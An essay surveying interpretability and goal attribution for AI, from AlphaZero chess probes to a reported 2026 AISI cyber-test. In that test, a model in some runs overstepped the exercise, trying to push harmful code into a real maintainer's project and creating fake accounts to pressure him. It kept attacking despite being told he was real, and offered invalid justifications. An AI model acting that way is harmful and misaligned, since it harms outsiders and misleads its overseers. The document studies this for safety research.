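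*High-Road and Low-Road Programs* (Michie, 1982) describes a class of problems for which every short program is too slow and every fast program is too large. Van Emden and Vellino argue that the most efficient workable program for such a problem lies between these extremes, and they see this as a reason to expect programs to contain something like concepts. However, a program can avoid both extremes without entering the human window. AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, searches only a tiny part of the game, and its network is far smaller than a table of all chess positions would be, but nobody can read its knowledge off its parameters.

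### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Like Leela, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its training used no human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked whether it had still learned ideas chess players would recognise. They trained a new copy for a million steps and saved versions along the way. For each concept, layer and saved version, they trained a probe, typically on 100,000 positions from human games. The concepts included parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation function and 116 others, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

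For many concepts the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 and then improved quickly. To find out which concepts went with AlphaZero's own judgement of a position, the researchers also fitted a formula that predicts its value head's output v from six Stockfish scores c₁ to c₆:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

The weights w show how much each score contributes to the prediction, and tanh keeps the result between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). A second formula used only the number of each kind of piece, and its weights could be read as piece values.

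| Training step | What appeared |
| --- | --- |
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to predict AlphaZero's evaluation |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to predict it |
| 32,000 | These three start to count for much more |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | AlphaZero settles on well-known opening moves |
| 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces approach the usual ones |

Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, studied games between the saved versions before he had seen these results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude idea of what the pieces are worth, and it lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. He thought the version from step 64,000 differed from the 32,000 version mainly in its understanding of king safety. This order, with piece values before king safety, matches the order in the table, which makes it less likely that the formula produced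 the pattern by accident.

A probe may be able to read a concept that plays no part in the network's decisions. For example, Stockfish has an "imbalance" score, which adjusts for particular combinations of pieces. Probes could read this score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer that feeds both outputs, and the score's weight in the formula was close to zero. The formula can't prove that the network uses a concept either, because when two scores usually rise and fall together, it may give weight to the wrong one. To find out what the network relies on, researchers have to change its activations, as they did with Leela.

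Human concepts also fit the stronger versions less well in some respects. As training went on, the probes became less accurate at predicting Stockfish's score for threats and, from the later layers, its material score. In the 12 positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score most overestimated it in White's favour, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network had already accounted for the capture, whereas Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search rather than its scoring formula.

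AlphaZero's choice of first move narrowed during training, whereas people's choices widened over the history of chess. AlphaZero began with all 20 first moves about equally likely, an uncertainty of 4.32 bits, which fell to 2.86 bits. In games before 1800, people almost always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, an uncertainty of 0.33 bits, which rose to 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century.

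Separate training runs also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, Black has two replies that experts consider equally good. One run gave one of these replies, a knight move, a probability of 92.8 per cent, while another gave it 5.5 per cent. Both runs had the same goal and rules, so AlphaZero's goal cannot explain why one run favoured the knight move.

### Looking for ideas that people don't have

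The probes could find only concepts for which someone had already written a formula. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses but people do not.

The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, because the idea behind the choice was then probably one AlphaZero had learned late. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers looked for a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer, that gives the preferred line a higher weighted total than the worse lines at every step. They chose the qualifying list with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most weights to zero. When a plan is to avoid something, the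 preferred line must have the lower total instead. Each list represents a candidate concept, and other positions that meet the same conditions serve as examples of it.

The method produces many candidate concepts, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the concept's examples. They trained this earlier version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Versions trained on a concept's examples improved much faster than versions trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

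The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each list of weights from patterns of activation in grandmasters' games, and then from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the better reconstruction however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1 per cent, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

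"Novel" here means only that AlphaZero's network represents the idea better with patterns from its own games than with patterns from a sample of human games. A grandmaster may still have had the idea, and Schut and colleagues accept that the new concepts are related to familiar ones such as sacrifices.

In one opening position, for example, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, where Black can drive it away by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. That pawn move weakens the black king's position. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, but White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

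### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles took part. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to solve puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. Each stage had four puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

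| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, though the fourth only slightly. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because the variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still fair evidence of an improvement. A cruder test, which counts only rises and falls, gives weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about 11 per cent of the time.

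The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. The study compared the pupil programs with others trained on random positions, but it had no comparison group for the grandmasters. The grandmasters may have learned only that AlphaZero's answers tend to be surprising, and started to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for players who look for such moves all the time. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, since the puzzles were divided at random. A group of equally strong players who saw AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions would have helped to test both explanations. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

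The researchers didn't tell the grandmasters the reasons for AlphaZero's moves or which puzzles belonged to the same concept. They taught by example to avoid the errors that a written explanation might introduce. The players found reasons for themselves. One wrote that a quiet queen move by AlphaZero stops a knight from coming in, protects a pawn and prepares a pawn advance on the other side of the board, which the player found "not natural".

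That is an intentional explanation supplied by a person. The test scores can show that the player got better at anticipating AlphaZero, but not that this reason played any part in AlphaZero's choice. Schut and colleagues also caution that their descriptions of the concepts may leave out part of what the weights capture.

### Do explanations help people predict?

People can like an explanation without learning anything from it. For this reason, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) separates its hypotheses about satisfaction, trust and mental effort from those about whether participants can recognise the cause of an agent's failure.

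*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well people could predict an agent's actions. Participants watched part of an agent's run, without knowing the pattern its behaviour followed, and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation, marked anything that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again. The explanation came from the paper's method, one of two simpler automatic methods, or a human expert.

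The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with the researchers' method as with the simpler methods or no explanation. If half the predictions were correct without the method, 80 to 95 per cent would be correct with it. The study found no significant difference between the researchers' explanations and the experts', but that doesn't prove they were equally good.

This is the clearest evidence here that explanations can improve forecasts. But it compares ways of producing an explanation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning goals or beliefs. People also made both predictions about the same run, so the result doesn't show how well they would have predicted the agent in a new situation.

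Results were much weaker when people had to work out the goal for themselves. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants saw explanations of an agent's decisions in a video game and chose which of four goals it had, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Accuracy was close to this for several goals, but the better results included 50.5 per cent for an agent trained to lose a life and 46.5 per cent for one trained to survive. Each figure is based on 100 answers, so anything from about 17 to 33 per cent could be the result of guessing.

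One of the methods, SARFA, indicates which features of the input mattered most to the network's decision. It led people to choose the same wrong goal consistently. This is worse than leaving them unsure, because an operator with a wrong idea of a machine's goal will make confident predictions based on it.

People are better at guessing a robot's goal when it announces the right parts of its plan. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) reports a user study in which participants guessed a robot's goal as it announced its planned actions one by one. The robot announced them from first to last, from last to first, or in order of how informative they would be to a listener. To find the informative order, a program repeatedly chose the announcement that it estimated would make the true plan seem most probable to a listener.

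Suppose a listener thinks four goals are equally likely. "I will cross the corridor" fits all four, so the probability of the true goal stays at 25 per cent. "I will unlock the blue door" fits two, which raises it to 50 per cent. "I will put the cup on the table" fits only one, so the listener knows the goal. In the study, participants guessed the goal much sooner with the informative order. On average, the most informative actions to announce were those that directly achieve part of the goal.

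A robot can also act in ways that make its goal clearer, though this involves a trade-off. In another experiment, with a simulated observer instead of people, Persiani and Hellström trained agents to cross tunnels while walking on cells of a favourite colour. They then rewarded an agent for actions that would reveal its preference.

| Weight on being understood | Clarity to the observer | Tunnels completed |
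| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 96% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 87% |

Most of the gain in clarity required little sacrifice, but the last part required much more. Michie's proposal to build programs for the human window may involve a similar trade-off, because a program that must stay understandable may be unable to play some of its best moves.

In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and Truong (2025) showed participants an agent that collected keys hidden in boxes, and asked them to rank statements about what it believed was in each box. Accuracy and informativeness together predicted the rankings fairly well, but the best single predictor was whether the belief had made a difference to what the agent did. For example, if the agent walks past two boxes to open a third, people would rather hear that it thought the key was in the third box than that it correctly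 thought the first didn't contain some object it didn't need. This is close to McCarthy's counterfactual test. But the participants did not make forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations they preferred would have helped them predict the agent's behaviour.

None of these studies compares an explanation in terms of goals and beliefs with an equally long one in terms of rules or mechanism. The program that brings its queen out early would suit such a comparison. One group could read that the program wants the centre and will use its queen to save its knights, a second could read a description of its tactics, and a third could read nothing. All three groups would then predict its moves against a weak opponent they had not seen it play.

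### Putting the reasons into words

Chess commentary supplies the reasons that example positions leave out. Van Emden and Vellino imagine a tournament in which grandmasters may consult a program as they play. A grandmaster with a reasonable move in mind will probably not give it up just because the program displays a better one, but might if given a good reason. They propose a version of Turing's test in which a machine must play chess, comment on its opponent's moves and explain its own. When they wrote, they knew of no program that could pass.

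Computers can now write fluent chess commentary, and another program can often check whether it is right about the chess. For example, the commentary might claim that the bishop's detour to g5 matters because it draws the pawn to h6. To test this, the program can put the pawn back on its starting square and see whether the queen sacrifice still works. If it doesn't, the claim is right.

The other is whether the comment gives the program's actual reason for the move. A comment can be correct about the position and still get this wrong. In the puzzle with the mate on f1, a commentator might write that Leela's network retreated its queen to c8 because it had overlooked the capture. The comment would correctly identify the winning move, but it would give the wrong cause, because Sandmann and colleagues found that the network ranked the capture first until its last layers. A coach who believed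 the comment would give the network more exercises in finding mates, when its problem is that it plays too safe.

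## Language-model agents: explaining conduct by beliefs and goals

A coach who misunderstands why Leela avoided a sacrifice at least knows that the program is supposed to win, but a language model's goal is in doubt. A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text, and its makers train it further to follow instructions and finish tasks. As an *agent*, it also runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step, sometimes for hours on its own. Its training rewards many kinds of behaviour, and nobody writes a goal into it. Anyone explaining its conduct by its goals has to infer them from that conduct, and can use the explanation to predict something new only if the same goals and beliefs hold in new situations.

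### Two agents with the same record

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out the limits of this inference. They assume that the agent behaves as if guided by a *world model*, a model of what causes what, including the effects of its own actions. The agent takes whichever action has the highest expected utility according to that model, where utility is a score from 0 to 1 for how well things turn out. The argument does not require the model to be a separate part of the machine.

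They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning its world model is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where people have watched it. The observer is assumed to know those effects too, and to know what counts as utility. These assumptions give the observer a lot of information, but not enough to predict what the agent will do in other environments.

The researchers' example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, say a tablet and an injection.

 

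Five types of patient are equally common, and the agent cannot tell them apart. Some have good blood pressure and some poor. Two agents, A and B, have different world models:

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | What cures them, as observed | With good pressure, according to A | With good pressure, according to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Good | Injection | Injection | Injection |
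| 2 | Poor | Injection | Neither | Tablet |
| 3 | Poor | Tablet | Injection | Tablet |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | Injection | Tablet |
| Cured by tablet | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Cured by injection | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both agents give everyone the injection, because it cures 60 per cent of patients and the tablet cures 40 per cent. Then the patients start taking a second drug that gives all of them good blood pressure. Agent A keeps giving the injection, and agent B switches to the tablet.

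The two models agree about types 1 and 4, who had good blood pressure all along. They differ only about the other three types, whom nobody has seen with good blood pressure. An observer would be right to say that both agents want to cure patients and know what the treatments do, but still couldn't tell which agent will switch.

### How much a record can rule out

The main result of Bellot and colleagues gives the exact condition under which an observer can exclude an action. When the agent knows nothing else about the patient, the injection's advantage over the tablet, in the agent's own estimation, could be as low as

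P(good pressure and cured by injection) − P(good pressure and cured by tablet) − P(poor pressure)

This assumes that the injection cures none of the patients who used to have poor blood pressure, and the tablet cures all of them, once the drug has changed their pressure. That is the worst case for the injection and the best for the tablet. In the example, the injection's advantage is then 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which is what agent B believes. The same calculation for the tablet's advantage gives −0.8. Neither number is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

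If the number is above zero for some pair of actions, the agent is *weakly predictable*, meaning that there is at least one action it will certainly not take. If the number is zero or less for every pair, there are always two world models that fit the whole record but lead to different choices, so a better analysis of the same record would not help. When the agent also knows some facts about the patient, the formula divides each estimate by the largest share of patients who could match those facts after the change.

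Among patients with good blood pressure, the injection cures everyone and the tablet half. If a share s of the observed patients have good pressure, the formula gives a worst case of s − 0.5s − (1 − s), or 1.5s − 1, so the observer can exclude the tablet once s is more than two-thirds. Even if the injection always worked in these patients and the tablet never did, s would have to be more than half. A record is therefore a good guide to a new environment when the new condition was already common in the old one, but people test language-model agents largely to learn about conditions that were rare or absent before.

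The range narrows if the observer watches the agent in several environments and widens if the assumptions are relaxed. If the agent's beliefs about the observed cases may be slightly off, the two worst cases in the example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent pursues some stand-in for health that is present at least 90 per cent of the time when the patient is cured, the worst cases are at least −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer can assume nothing about how the agent's real goal relates to the measured one, both fall to −1, and the observer can infer nothing about the choice from the record. The same happens when the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed and the observer knows nothing about how the agent interprets the change.

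That next-to-last case is the worrying one for language models. Bellot and colleagues assume the agent's utility is known and ask about its beliefs, but with a language-model agent both are uncertain.

### An attack on a real person during a test

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

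In the most serious run, the agent tried and failed to get harmful code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

The model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". A simple intentional explanation is that it wanted to finish the task and believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, so it did something that would have hurt nobody if that had been true. But in August, AISI's researchers were still unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

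If the explanation is right, a model that learns the maintainer is real should stop. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model regularly replaces the record of its work with a summary so that it doesn't run out of room. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its commands so that nothing reached the outside world. In separate runs, they instead asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

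After about four additions, the model usually described the attack in its answers as harmful and outside the test. But its conduct stayed the same, and even with all 16 additions it went on with the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

### What the replays leave open

This rules out the simple version of the explanation, in which the model attacked because it lacked the relevant information. By McCarthy's counterfactual test, its conduct did not depend on what it had read about the maintainer. But the researchers changed what the model had read, which is not quite the same as changing what it believed, so several explanations remain possible.

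The model may have disbelieved the additions. The replays were simulations, so a model that thought the maintainer wasn't real was right. Järviniemi and colleagues left another model, GPT-6 Astra, out of these results because it so often recognised the simulation, but they think this matters much less for Mythos 5. In a larger evaluation, Mythos 5 wrote in fewer than a tenth of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, though it often considered whether the websites it reached were part of the exercise. It also answered that the maintainer was real when asked, which is hard to reconcile with disbelief unless being asked made it assess the evidence differently.

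Järviniemi and colleagues favour *motivated reasoning* as the explanation, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A person who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it shouldn't have changed the odds. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

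On this account, the model's pursuit of the task led both to the attack and to the statement that nobody real was involved. The simple explanation, that the model attacked because it believed the maintainer was not real, would then be wrong. This would also explain why correcting the statement did not stop the attack.

Or the models may never have considered harm. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking runs in the replays contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model might have been able to give the information when asked but not used it during the task, much as the look-ahead in Leela's network could find a winning move that the network then failed to play.

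Sixteen additions about the facts made no difference to the attack rate, but a section forbidding the attack cut it to 12 per cent (with so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent). An agent would behave this way if it took its limits more from its instructions than from the harm it might do. However, the researchers tested the prohibition only on top of the other 16 changes, so its effect without them is unknown.

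Their own suggestion for why the model's answers and conduct differ is closer to the design stance. Training may have taught the model to judge harm correctly when asked directly, but not during a long, difficult task. They could not check this because they lacked the necessary information about Anthropic's training.

### Anthropic's replays and the newer models

Anthropic also ran replays from a chosen point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic said the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to hacking and pointed to wider problems with how the model behaves in evaluations, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

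The two organisations disagree about why later models attack less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as better training and greater awareness of being tested. In AISI's 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. But the later Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement would remain without this suspicion.

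In this evaluation, neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Opus 5.5 ever delivered harmful code, but their written reasoning differed. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. If those reasons are the real ones, removing the obstacles should make GPT-5.5 attack more often and have little effect on Opus 5.5. The attack rates alone don't show this difference, and the researchers had no independent way to verify the models' own accounts of their reasons.

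### Is there a fact about what an agent wants?

Investigators on both sides explained the incident in terms of goals, beliefs and biased reasoning. The philosopher Christian List thinks such explanations can be indispensable. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) points out that economics, history and the law all treat people as agents who choose, and that these fields would have to replace their whole way of explaining behaviour if they dropped this assumption. List proposes judging machines by the same standard, which is whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent. Being made of mindless parts does not rule a system out, since people are also made of mindless parts.

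There is also a practical argument for explaining language-model agents by their beliefs and goals. Their networks contain billions of adjustable numbers, and people need to predict what the agents will do in untested situations. A prediction such as "It will keep working at the task and find reasons why that is acceptable" is vague, but people can use it today and check whether it is false.

List also requires that an agent's intentional states make a difference to what it does. The replays can help show which states do. Information that the maintainer was real made no difference, while a prohibition seems to have made a large one. List's requirement is stricter than asking whether an intentional description sounds natural, which it nearly always will for a system that writes fluent English. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept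 that such systems can support "as-if" descriptions involving goals. They treat whether anything stronger is justified as a separate question, to be answered for each capacity individually.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start with a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it pursues that goal. Suppose a mouse in a maze chooses between two paths at each junction. If it always turns towards the cheese, assuming it wants cheese removes the full bit of uncertainty about each turn. If it turns towards the cheese nine times in ten, the assumption removes about 0.53 bits, and if it wanders at random, the assumption removes none.

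Without cheese in the maze, no path is better than any other, so a mouse searching for cheese scores the same as one wandering aimlessly. MacDermott and colleagues give every mouse in that maze a score of zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score there. A low score can mean that the mouse lacks the goal or that it had no chance to show it.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can always add another condition to the description. The incident is likewise consistent with Mythos 5 trying to obtain the protected data, complete whatever task it had, or produce something that would pass for success. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a bias towards completing assigned tasks but say it is difficult to analyse.

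Attributing goals is harder when there are several agents. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the second mouse may be reasoning about the first. The calculations soon become intractable. The problem of detail also arises when researchers look inside a system, because to train a probe for goals they must first choose examples of systems that have them. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

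Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on which goals the observer thought to compare. But once someone has specified two goals and found a situation in which they lead to different actions, the observer does not determine what the system does there. For example, if the data were replaced by a convincing fake, an agent that wanted the data would act differently from one that wanted to appear successful. Difficulty of calculation is even weaker evidence, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something does not show it is absent. Their argument counts against using a single number for how goal-directed a system is, but much less against comparing particular explanations, which was the purpose of AISI's replays.

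### What traced circuits have predicted

The need to finish the task may have produced the statement that the maintainer was unreal, but checking this would require tracing causes inside the network. Researchers have traced such causes in much simpler cases. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied circuits in an older, smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute network made of *features*, components that tend to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how features influenced one another and the model's next word. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by changing that model's activations.

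When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph showed an intermediate step that represented Texas. If the model used this step to get its answer, replacing Texas with California should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did. In another test, the model wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". The graph suggested that the model had selected this word before starting the line. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different second line, which ended in "habit".

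Two other cases bear on whether to trust a model's stated reasons. The model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. When a user suggested an answer to a calculation too hard for the model, the graph showed the model working backwards from that answer to choose an intermediate figure that would lead to it. Lindsey and colleagues called this motivated reasoning too, and here they could point to the path from the user's answer to the invented step.

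These predictions are about how one response changes when an experimenter alters something inside the model. They are good evidence about causes, but they do not forecast what the model will do in a new situation. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also leave out what determines where the attention heads attend. Mythos 5's attack came after a very long series of steps rather than a single short prompt.

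### Complete understanding or useful parts

Interpretability researchers disagree about what to do with such partial success. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They recommend starting from a concrete problem, trying simple methods first and judging the work by measurable results. Earlier that year, the team had found that an ordinary probe recognised harmful requests better than one built on a popular method of splitting activations into features, especially for kinds of request missing from the training examples.

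Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the larger aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), citing progress towards circuits that are simpler and more faithful to what the network does. Gao and colleagues had trained small language models in which nearly all the connections were zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, they isolated circuits small enough for a person to understand. Each circuit could do its task with the rest of the network disabled, and was also necessary for the network to do it. Such models take far more compute to train than ordinary ones of the same ability, so the method is still far from explaining a model like Mythos 5.

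The Leela case supports both sides. Knowing about its look-ahead was not enough to predict its moves in the forgotten puzzles, which is a reason to want the whole mechanism, but only a test on puzzles it failed showed that anything was missing. By the pragmatic standard, a probe of Mythos 5 that could identify in advance the 3 runs in 25 that would ignore the prohibition would be worth having, even if nobody could say what the rest of the network was doing.
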